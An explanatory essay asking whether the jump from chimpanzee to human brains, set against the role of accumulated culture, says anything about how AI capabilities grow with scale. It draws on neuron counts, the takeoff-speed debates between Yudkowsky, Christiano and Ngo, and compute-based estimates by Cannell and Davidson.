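Many people expect the human difference to lie in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats a classic measurement in which this region takes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) finds that it contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Both findings could be true, since the first is about the share of tissue and the second is about the share of neurons, and anatomists draw the region's boundary in different places. A larger share of tissue with the same share of neurons would mean more room for connections.

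Human neurons are also less distinctive than people might have guessed. In humans, prefrontal neurons have more elaborate branches than neurons in the areas that handle touch and movement. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports the same pattern in chimpanzees, so it probably predates the split between the two lineages.

The evidence is better for a change in long-distance wiring. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects regions humans use for language, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. But some rewiring may come with growth. When a brain triples its neurons, the number of possible pairs rises about ninefold, and the skull has no room for nine times as many fibres. Each neuron must then connect to a smaller share of the others, which leaves regions more independent and perhaps more specialized.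 The claim that two brains differ only in size is therefore stronger than the claim that they differ only in size and its effects. The arcuate fasciculus is hard to reconcile even with the weaker claim, because crowding doesn't explain why this particular bundle grew.

Two of the best-known human-specific genes are ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL. Both arose when older genes were duplicated, and chimpanzees have no working version of either. Both genes add neurons, although people sometimes cite them as proof that humans have something more than size. ARHGAP11B multiplies a type of stem cell that produces neurons before birth. When researchers put the gene into the fetuses of marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains, the cortex grew larger and began to fold. NOTCH2NL delays stem cells from turning into neurons, so they divide more times first.

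SRGAP2C, another human gene duplicate, is stronger evidence against the scale-only premise because it acts on synapses. In mice, it slows synapse development and leaves cortical neurons with more synapses. This shows that evolution changed the connections of human neurons as well as their number, though mouse experiments can't show how much this matters to human thought.

Humans also take longer to develop. A newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 40% of its adult size, and a newborn human's is about 30%. Nerve fibres in the human cortex keep gaining insulation into adulthood, whereas in chimpanzees this largely ends by sexual maturity. A human brain therefore does more of its growing while learning from the world. This is still a quantitative difference, but it is in development time, which neuron counts don't measure.

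### Elephants, whales and crows

If a large brain were enough to produce human abilities, other animals with large brains should have similar abilities. The last column of the table gives the number of neurons in the cortex or, for birds, in the pallium, the corresponding region.

| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
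| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | no count | 37.2 billion (disputed) |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | about 28 billion (calculated) | 6–7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

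An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but it doesn't do geometry. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the demands of controlling a trunk. The count comes from only one elephant, but the result is too lopsided for ordinary variation between elephants to explain.

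Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to a species' mental ability. After counting the elephant's neurons, she and her colleagues emphasized the cortex alone. The change is reasonable, since cerebellar neurons are mostly tiny cells of a single type, but it abandons the idea that neurons matter equally wherever they are. Because the hypothesis was changed to fit the elephant, it needs a new test.

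Whales could be a counterexample to the idea that brains differ only in scale. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology on ten pilot whales, a kind of large dolphin. They estimated 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, nearly twice the human figure from similar methods, and concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't be what makes humans cleverer than whales. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* also gives higher cortical neuron counts for pilot whales and killer whales than for humans.

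Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the whale counts are far too high. Stereology had given the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They turned half of a minke's brain into soup, including 148 blocks of cortex, and arrived at 3.2 billion, about what one would expect from whales' land relatives, such as pigs and giraffes. By the same reasoning, they predict about 3 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the species Mortensen's team studied. They attribute the older figures to sampling. The earlier minke study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

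Small samples can't be the whole explanation. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 neurons per whale, which gives a random error of roughly 7%, and their ten estimates all fell between 29 and 46 billion. An error that small can't account for the gap between 3 billion and 37 billion. Either something consistently inflates the older counts in whales, or pilot whales have a far denser cortex than minkes. The fourfold disagreement about the minke makes the first explanation more likely. But the new minke figure comes from a single animal, and Herculano-Houzel, who helped produce it, invented the soup method and has long defended the hypothesis at stake. Using that method on a pilot whale would probably settle the matter.

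If Mortensen and colleagues are right, an animal can have twice as many cortical neurons as a human without human abilities, so neuron count alone is clearly not enough to produce them. If they are wrong, humans have more cortical neurons than any other animal in the table, as Herculano-Houzel's hypothesis requires. Even then, the minke whale team warn against treating all neurons as equal, because a minke's cortical neurons have fewer branches than a giraffe's and contain a protein that may divert some of their energy into producing heat. The team also predict from the minke's neuron count that its intelligence falls between that of monkeys and great apes. That prediction would have to be tested before it could count as evidence that neuron counts predict intelligence.

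Crows and parrots are the opposite case. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that these birds pack neurons into the forebrain much more tightly than primates do. A macaw's brain weighs less than a quarter of a rhesus monkey's but has slightly more neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the neocortex in mammals. Some crows make tools, and ravens have done about as well as apes on certain tests of planning. This supports the view that the number of neurons matters more than brain mass. But a raven has less than a fifth as many pallial neurons as a chimpanzee, so the number of neurons can't be decisive on those tests either. The bird pallium also lacks the six layers of the mammalian neocortex, which suggests that more than one design can produce clever behaviour.

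### Brain size among people

Humans all have much the same kind of brain, so comparing people with each other removes many of the differences between species. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Differences in volume therefore account for about 6% of the variation in scores. If one standard deviation in brain volume is about 10%, someone with a brain 10% larger than average would probably score three or four IQ points above average. Part of this modest effect may come from something that improves both brain volume and scores, such as good nutrition in childhood.

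Brain volume may also be a poor measure of neuron count within a species. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* examined 19 mice and found that those with larger brains did not have more neurons. If the same is true of people, the correlation provides almost no evidence about the effect of extra neurons. Nobody can safely extrapolate, either, from the effect of a 10% difference to that of the threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans.

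The strict premise that the brains differ only in scale also fails for chimpanzees and humans, because of SRGAP2C, the arcuate fasciculus and the longer human childhood. But the word "mainly" in the first step of the worm argument is defensible for chimpanzees and humans, though not for the worm. Anatomists have found no large structure in the human brain that chimpanzees lack, and two of the best-known genetic changes produced more ordinary neurons. The comparison with elephants suggests that the extra neurons had to be in the right place, in a brain that could already use them. It is harder to say how much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans these neurons explain, since humans also have language and the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations.

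## Did larger brains or accumulated culture set humans apart?

A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a human, but a human also grows up among people who talk, teach and write things down. The worm argument is strongest if the extra neurons explain most of the difference in ability between the two species. If accumulated knowledge explains most of it, enlarging an AI system might add much less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, because developers already train language models on a large share of what people have written.

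### Two accounts of the human advantage

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the brain was the main thing that set humans apart. Yudkowsky made their case more fully in an online debate with Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later designed nuclear power stations. Selection adds genes slowly, so it can't have supplied separate abilities for chemistry, metallurgy and reactor physics. Yudkowsky concludes that some small change made humans capable of all these subjects together.

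The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his book *The Secret of Our Success* that accumulated culture, more than larger brains, set humans apart. A reader summarizes his case in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the chimpanzee analogy. Humans are unusually good at learning from demonstrations, so each generation can keep the last one's techniques and add a few. Most people can learn arithmetic, for example, but very few could have invented Arabic numerals. European explorers had brains as large as anyone's, yet many died in places where local people lived comfortably, because they didn't know the local techniques. Some isolated groups forgot how to build boats after their populations shrank.

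In Henrich's account, culture also enlarged the brain. Cooked food needs less digestion, so people who cooked could have smaller stomachs and larger brains. Larger brains then made them better at learning techniques such as cooking. If this is right, brain size is partly an effect of culture, and the two explanations overlap.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, describes culture as training data. A chimpanzee learns from one lifetime of experience, while language gives a human a compressed version of what everyone before them learned, so the experience behind one person's knowledge grows with the number of people and generations. Cannell accepts that scale alone produces some new abilities. He estimates that a human brain gets about ten times as much effective training as a chimpanzee's, mostly because humans have larger brains and longer childhoods. But he thinks the move from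 one lifetime's data to everyone's mattered more, and that AI can't repeat it.

### Modern brains without modern technology

Fossils from Morocco show that people with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, after 96% of our species' history had passed. Writing followed about 5,000 years ago, and modern science about 400 years ago. So if a human-sized brain is enough to produce human technology, it takes a very long time to do so.

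Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the human braincase reached its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, after brains had stopped growing larger. This may reflect some internal reorganization, so someone who thinks brains mattered more than culture could point to it, but the change was complete more than 20,000 years before farming began. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and Europeans probably separated around 50,000 years ago or earlier, and children from both groups can learn calculus. Unless that capacity evolved twice, people had it tens of thousands of years before calculus existed.

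To warn about the speed of progress, Yudkowsky and Soares write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the journey. But brain size hardly changed during the final stretch, so the fastest progress in human history came from something other than larger brains, most likely larger populations, better records and the methods of science.

The brain still matters. People had crossed the sea to Australia long before anyone farmed, which no chimpanzee could have done. Chimpanzees also can't simply pick up human culture. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him about 125 signs, but Terrace concluded that Nim never learned to form sentences. Producing science takes both a human brain and accumulated knowledge, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of that success each one contributed.

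### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues tried to test the two accounts against each other by experiment. They proposed that young children have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills later let them learn everything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

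Ten of the tasks were about the physical world: space, quantities and causes. The other six were social, and included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should lead by about the same margin on both sets of tasks. If Tomasello is right, they should lead only on the social tasks.

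| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a hidden reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
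| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone intended | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The overall scores fit Tomasello's prediction very well. They also count against the view that a larger brain gives a general advantage, because a two-and-a-half-year-old child's brain is already more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's.

The individual tasks support him less clearly. The social score averages three groups of tasks, one of which is just the demonstration task, with only three trials. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie in the physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant attempted only once. Without that trial, the children lead by about 73% to 67%. They did better than the chimpanzees on all three other tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the human speciality may be understanding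 hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example.

Age is another difficulty. The researchers tested toddlers to reduce the influence of culture, but the toddlers had most of their mental growth ahead of them, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would probably beat the chimpanzees on nearly all the physical tasks, but would also have had ten years of human teaching.

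The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) also objects that the experimenters spoke to the children during the tasks. The blogger guesses that children tested in silence would have done much worse, but admits that somebody would have to run that experiment. Herrmann and colleagues had considered whether the apes were uncomfortable with human testers. They found that the apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, and that boldness was unrelated to social scores. Shyness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the apes' results, but the children still had the advantage of being able to follow speech.

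They also mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have no accumulated technology, so reading human signals well is not enough to produce it. The ability to copy a new technique seems more important, and the children were far better at that than the apes.

### A threshold in copying

Small improvements in copying accuracy can have large effects. The AI researcher Richard Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how faithfully learners copy in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% through 100. The formula is 1/(1 − k), as in the nuclear pile, but here k is the chance of copying the skill correctly.

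Culture also has a critical value, because most skills have more than one learner. Suppose everyone who knows a technique shows it to m learners, and each masters it with probability p. Then m × p corresponds to k in the pile, and above 1 the technique spreads until everyone has it and people can begin to improve it. If p were 10%, the chimpanzees' score on the demonstration task, each expert would need more than ten learners for the technique to spread, but if p were 86%, the children's score, two would be enough.

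Real chimpanzees do better than this, because a young one may watch its mother crack nuts for years, while the experiment allowed only three trials. Still, copying is a more definite candidate for a critical quantity than anyone has found for intelligence as a whole. Someone can also accept the culture-first account and still believe in a threshold, because a modest change in the brain could have raised copying past the critical value, after which knowledge accumulated with little further change in the brain. But crossing this threshold makes a shared stock of knowledge grow, and a language model gets most of that stock during training.

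### What natural selection favoured

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) explained the human leap in a way that makes it a poor guide to AI. Natural selection hardly favoured chimpanzees for skill at making technology or passing on knowledge, so there may have been simple changes to the chimpanzee brain that would have greatly improved these skills but were not selected for. Even in humans, most of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation. Once conditions changed and selection favoured these skills, our ancestors improved at them quickly.

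AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. If a simple change could make systems much more useful, developers will probably find it early, while systems are still weak and the change helps only a little. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, even though evolution produced a leap.

Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless for building power stations because they aren't general thinkers, regardless of what evolution selected for. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality directly. But he argued that the existence of humans shows that a small change to a mind suited to chimpanzee life can produce one that handles far more subjects, and that AI developers may stumble on a similar change. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on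 the environment, and he noted that no other primate can drive a car with even ten times the human accident rate.

Nobody has measured the 95%, but the car is a good example of how most of the ingredients of an ability can be of little use without the rest. It doesn't show that the last ingredient was a better brain. A human from 100,000 years ago couldn't have built a car either, and Yudkowsky himself says that people needed "added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware" to get from handaxes to power stations. The small change he describes may have been whatever let people learn that tech, in which case most of the new subjects came from culture.

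Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. This claim could be wrong if language is of little use to an animal that can't yet think about much, or if language requires complicated machinery that chimpanzees lack. He gave only 30% to the claim that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement. Christiano's argument depends on both claims, so by these estimates it has at most a 30% chance of working, and 15% if the claims are independent.

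The 30% seems reasonable, because researchers do overlook things. Many gave up on neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about perceptrons in 1969. Developers also can't train directly for everything they want. They trained GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow, which is a little like evolution selecting for the ability to make handaxes and producing a species that could build power stations. But developers test their models constantly and have a strong commercial reason to exploit any useful skill they find. Natural selection does nothing similar, so Christiano's contrast probably still holds in a weaker form.

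### Steps that can happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that two steps from zero to one set humans apart from chimpanzees. Humans acquired symbolic language, and they began to build on their ancestors' inventions. Future minds can improve on our physics, but they can't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Both steps happened gradually and largely within human history, so Vinding thinks it is a mistake to credit them to the individual brain and then expect a similar leap from a better artificial one.

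He is right that nobody can take these particular steps twice. But there may be others, and how many depends on how one describes them. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and the expertise is lost when the expert dies, whereas a trained AI model can be copied in minutes with all its skills. One could describe this copying as a faster kind of teaching, a difference of degree, or equally as the first time any mind has been able to duplicate what it knows, a step from zero to one.

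Vinding also doubts there is much room above human ability, and uses chess as a test. A beginner has a rating of about 300, an expert 2,000 to 2,199, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player ever, reached 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3,600. The distance from beginner to Carlsen is therefore more than three times the distance from Carlsen to perfection. Computers needed more than 40 years, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

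This is good evidence that the range of human ability is wide, at least in chess. In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that the interval between a "village idiot" and Einstein was somewhat broader than he used to think, after Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. But the remaining 700 points or so between Carlsen and perfect play would still decide a match. By the rating formula, Carlsen would score about 1.6% of the points against a perfect player. If we ignore draws, his chance of winning a best-of-eleven match would be less than one in 100 million. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible move in every position, and nobody knows how far above human level the ceiling is in engineering or persuasion.

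Vinding also argues, as does Robin Hanson, that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, while we can use physics, economics and game theory to understand minds far more capable than our own. This is only partly reassuring, because a chess player can understand exactly what a perfect player is trying to do and still have no idea which move comes next.

### A different missing piece

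In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Ngo said he had once found the chimpanzee analogy fairly compelling. He changed his mind after looking at the details, because he thought a sharp cultural shift had caused part of humans' leap beyond chimpanzees, and AI training would not include such a shift.

Yudkowsky answered that AI will have advantages that humans lacked. Human brains can't grow or merge, but a developer might be able to run more and more of an AI system and join the parts together. Ngo objected that a trained neural network was hard to improve by giving it more computation. This was fair in 2021, but developers have since trained models that do better when they spend longer on an answer.

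Yudkowsky answered more generally that complicated processes often have thresholds, and that human history had one involving communication or culture. He thinks the story of AI looks smooth in advance only because nobody knows it yet, so he expects "some weird thresholds" there too.

Ngo replied that people will do whatever AI can't. If early humans had lived beside an older species with its own culture, they could have borrowed its knowledge and would have developed more gradually. Similarly, an AI that can do nine tenths of a job is already valuable, because a person can do the rest. This is a good reason to expect smaller jumps in AI's consequences, but no reason to expect smoother growth in its abilities. The argument also stops applying once a system can do the last tenth by itself.

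In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede a good deal to the culture-first account. They accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that AI could lack something else, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training, and might suddenly become much more capable once developers add it.

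Memory is a plausible candidate. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. (The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when AI capabilities leap ahead of the methods that keep AI safe.) Pope thinks humans leapt ahead because they became able to pass on what they learned, and that AI training has no similar loss to fix. But a model that learns nothing permanent from its work after training is in a similar position to those animals. Fixing this could bring a large gain, though probably a smaller one than humans had, because the model would already start with most of humanity's written knowledge.

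This reply, however, weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, which was persuasive because it linked a jump in capability to one particular change, a larger brain. If the missing piece could be almost anything, the comparison no longer gives a reason to expect a jump from a larger model in particular.

### What one case can support

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discusses what happens when non-human species of different intelligence live side by side. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards' lives, and leopards sometimes kill them. There seems to be no rule among these animals that the cleverest species takes over. Humans are the only case of such dominance, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often an increase in intelligence leads to it.

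A single case can still change a reasonable person's mind, but Christiano noticed a limit to how much. Call the two hypotheses "jumpy", meaning that intelligence naturally advances by leaps, and "smooth". Let q be the probability, if "smooth" is true, that selection would have shifted in the way he describes and produced a human leap anyway. The leap has a probability of at least q under "smooth" and at most 1 under "jumpy", so by Bayes' rule, seeing it can multiply the odds in favour of "jumpy" by at most 1/q.

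Suppose someone initially gives "jumpy" a 20% chance. The human case can raise this to at most 45% if q is 30%, or 93% if q is 2%. Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano is in effect that q is small, because theories that explain away an awkward fact often had a low probability before anyone knew the fact.

Other cases in which evolution went a very long time without a simple, valuable change would be evidence for a larger q. Ngo suggested multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared within a few tens of millions of years. He wasn't sure that either qualified.

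## Does the argument carry over to artificial neural networks?

Even if extra neurons were the main reason apes became human, a larger language model might not change in a similar way, because it has no living neurons, no body and no childhood. The worm argument therefore needs step 3, the claim that artificial networks resemble brains in whatever respect makes scale matter. To test that claim, we need to know what in a network corresponds to the size of a brain.

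### Synapses and parameters

People usually compare the number of parameters in an artificial neural network with the number of synapses in a brain. Quanta Magazine puts the human brain at 100 trillion connections, which is about 570 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

The 100 trillion figure is rough. A typical neuron in the cortex has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the cortex's 16 billion neurons alone have 16 to 160 trillion, or between 90 and 900 times the number of parameters in GPT-3. Applying the same range to all 86 billion neurons in the brain would give 86 to 860 trillion synapses, but that is too high because about 70 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of synapses each.

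By the same arithmetic, a mouse with 70 million neurons has between 70 and 700 billion synapses, a range that includes GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Yet GPT-3 can write passable poetry but can't move around a room, find food or escape a predator as a mouse can. There is a similar mismatch in hearing, which takes up roughly 7% of the human cortex, or at least a trillion synapses. OpenAI's Whisper has only about 1.5 billion parameters and transcribes clear speech nearly as well as people do, although the auditory cortex does much more than transcribe.

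The units also differ. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed after training. The effect of a synapse depends on timing, on where it sits on the receiving cell, and on slower chemicals that alter how whole regions of the brain respond. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one real neuron. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* concludes that many of the brain's neurons may be better thought of as small deep networks, in which case a count of synapses greatly understates the brain's size. But copying everything a neuron does is harder than copying what the brain uses it for, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator is harder than adding two numbers.

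Other differences favour the network. Synapses are noisy, so each one can probably store only a few bits. Some image-recognition networks also apply the same weights to every part of a picture, whereas the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part.

The number of parameters also doesn't measure how much a network has learned. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It did better than GPT-3, which is two and a half times as large, mainly because it learned from more than four times as much text. DeepMind found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of training compute if they increase parameters and data together, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, a model three times as large needs about nine times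 as much compute. Training compute is therefore a better measure of an AI model's scale than parameters alone. Its counterpart in an animal is all the computation the brain does while it learns, which anatomists can't count under a microscope.

Artificial networks have one large advantage over animals as evidence, because researchers can vary a network's size while keeping almost everything else the same, which they can't do with an animal's brain. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the same basic design and the same amount of text. These models fit the scale-only premise far better than any two species do.

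This supports the worm argument's conclusion more than its analogy. Researchers can directly observe how growth changes networks, at least at sizes that developers have already built, so they don't need evidence from brains for those. Brains are mainly useful as evidence about sizes that nobody has tried.

### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the case that the argument carries over to artificial networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. If it is true, the argument can carry over even if brains and artificial networks differ in detail, because both become intelligent in this way.

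Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but otherwise much the same, with a design from early 2018. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, though nobody had built in a mechanism for this. Its prediction error also continued the downward trend seen in smaller models, though Branwen had expected the improvement to slow by then.

Branwen suggested why size might produce new abilities. Addition illustrates the idea. A model trained on only a few hundred sums can do well by memorizing them. But there are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, so a model trained on sums of every kind would need an enormous table to memorize them, and a general procedure for adding takes up less room. With enough capacity and enough varied data, training therefore eventually favours the procedure, perhaps abruptly. Branwen thinks that,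 similarly, a model trained on enough tasks does best by learning how to learn new ones.

This is a plausible way for a difference in amount to become a difference in kind, and it doesn't depend on brains. But Branwen offered it as a guess about questions that researchers were still debating. It also gives a reason to expect only abilities that help a network predict its training data. Developers have since added training that rewards models for correct answers to problems, so later progress isn't a clean test of the hypothesis.

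Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 why most animals have small brains even if scale is useful. A large brain helps only after it has learned something, and a small animal may not live that long. If a mouse has a 50% chance of dying in any three months, only about one mouse in 1,000 survives for 30 months, so few would live to benefit from a long childhood. A large brain also uses energy that could go into muscles or into fighting disease. By contrast, ten times as much training costs an AI developer only about ten times as much. Shulman's explanation accounts for small brains, but it isn't evidence that artificial networks benefit from scale as brains do.

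### Cannell's ranking

Jacob Cannell, who described culture as training data, tried in 2022 to put brains and networks on a single scale. His formula is P = CT, where C is the number of operations a system performs in each cycle and T is the number of cycles it spends learning. He claims that the abilities of the best systems rise with P, provided that their designs are flexible and efficient. These are some of the systems he ranked:

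| System | P (operations) | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 10^11 | lives as a roundworm |
| Small digit-reading network | 10^14 | reads handwritten digits |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | flies, forages |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | labels photographs |
| Lizard | 10^19 | runs, hunts |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | plays Go at professional level |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | ambushes, plays |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | uses tools, plans |
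| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | many language tasks |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | many language tasks |
| Human | 10^25 | general intelligence |
| Ethereum | 5 × 10^28 | none |

A rough calculation reproduces the worm's figure. If each of its roughly 7,300 connections acts ten times a second for two weeks, the total is about 10^11 operations. For a human with 100 trillion connections, the same method gives about 10^24 by age 30, a tenth of Cannell's figure. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith reached a similar rate for the brain after consulting more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does.

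Ranking the six animals by P gives an order that few people would dispute. But ranking them by number of neurons gives the same order, so this comparison can't show that lifetime computation matters beyond size.

Artificial neural networks fit the argument less well than brains do. AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in the world with one 20,000th of a human's P, while AlexNet has five times a honey bee's P but can't find flowers as a bee does. Cannell replies that these networks are specialists, so it is fairer to compare each one with the part of the brain that does the same job. He estimates 10^24 operations for the human language areas, only slightly above GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which is a more impressive match. However, he judged for himself how the abilities compared, and when a language model lacked an ability, such as long-term memory, he attributed that ability to another part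 of the brain.

The computers of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, performed 5,000 times as many operations as Cannell assigns to a human, but they learned nothing because they were only guessing numbers. Cannell accepts that P limits ability but doesn't guarantee it. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person but could not learn a job over several months as a new employee does. It shows that a network can have a human's P without having a human's abilities. This doesn't refute Cannell, who had allowed that AI might need new algorithms as well as scale.

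### From chimpanzees to a compute budget

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used animal brains to estimate how much more effective compute developers would need to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so switching to an algorithm that learns equally well with half the operations doubles effective compute.

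Davidson assumed that a 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 24 such increases (1.1^24 ≈ 10), which would add about 120 points. He guessed that this was enough to cross the gap. By DeepMind's rule, a model ten times as large needs 100 times as much training compute, so this evidence suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude in compute.

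In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson made a similar calculation from chimpanzees. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human cognitive tasks even after evolving to do them, then making a model three times as large, with about ten times as much training compute, might be enough to take it from 20% of those tasks to 100%. It might take even less compute, because a model three times as large would normally get three times as much data, while humans spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do.

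The progress of language models suggested a wider gap. Davidson noted that OpenAI had used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Judging by the two models' abilities, he guessed that two more steps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might be needed. His overall best guess was four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was possible. At the pace he expected without help from AI, developers would take about eight years to cross four orders of magnitude, but only two or three to cross two.

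Davidson rightly called his IQ calculation heroic. With the weaker correlation that Pietschnig's team found, a brain ten times as large would gain only about 87 IQ points. IQ is also a ranking of people, and only about one person in a quadrillion would score 220, so we can't determine what that score means by testing people.

The chimpanzee calculation has the same weakness that Henrich and others found in the chimpanzee analogy. It attributes the whole gap between chimpanzees and humans to the brain and none of it to culture. Davidson pointed out another problem, that both calculations treat intelligence as a single line with chimpanzees below humans. AI might do 20% of tasks by exploiting special strengths, such as memorizing huge amounts of text, while remaining very far from doing the rest. The gap would then be much wider than the one between chimpanzees and humans.

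### Brains learn from life and language models learn from text

Evolution tuned each animal's brain to run a particular body. Quanta Magazine describes a neuron in the maggot with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, whose only job is to signal how far the animal's body has stretched. A language model has no body to monitor, and its training starts from text that humans have written.

The animal series is therefore a poor guide to the order in which AI gains abilities. Animals could move around a cluttered landscape hundreds of millions of years before any could talk, whereas AI systems could hold a conversation before they could reliably tidy a room. An AI model with as much computing power as a chimpanzee's brain would not have a chimpanzee's mix of abilities, and tripling that power wouldn't repeat the particular step our ancestors took.

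Someone who accepts step 3 can give up the order of abilities and keep the general claim that scale produces new ones. The amount of data that language models need is a harder objection to answer. A person who read 250 words a minute without sleeping for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much. Systems that need such different amounts of experience to learn a language may also benefit differently from extra size.

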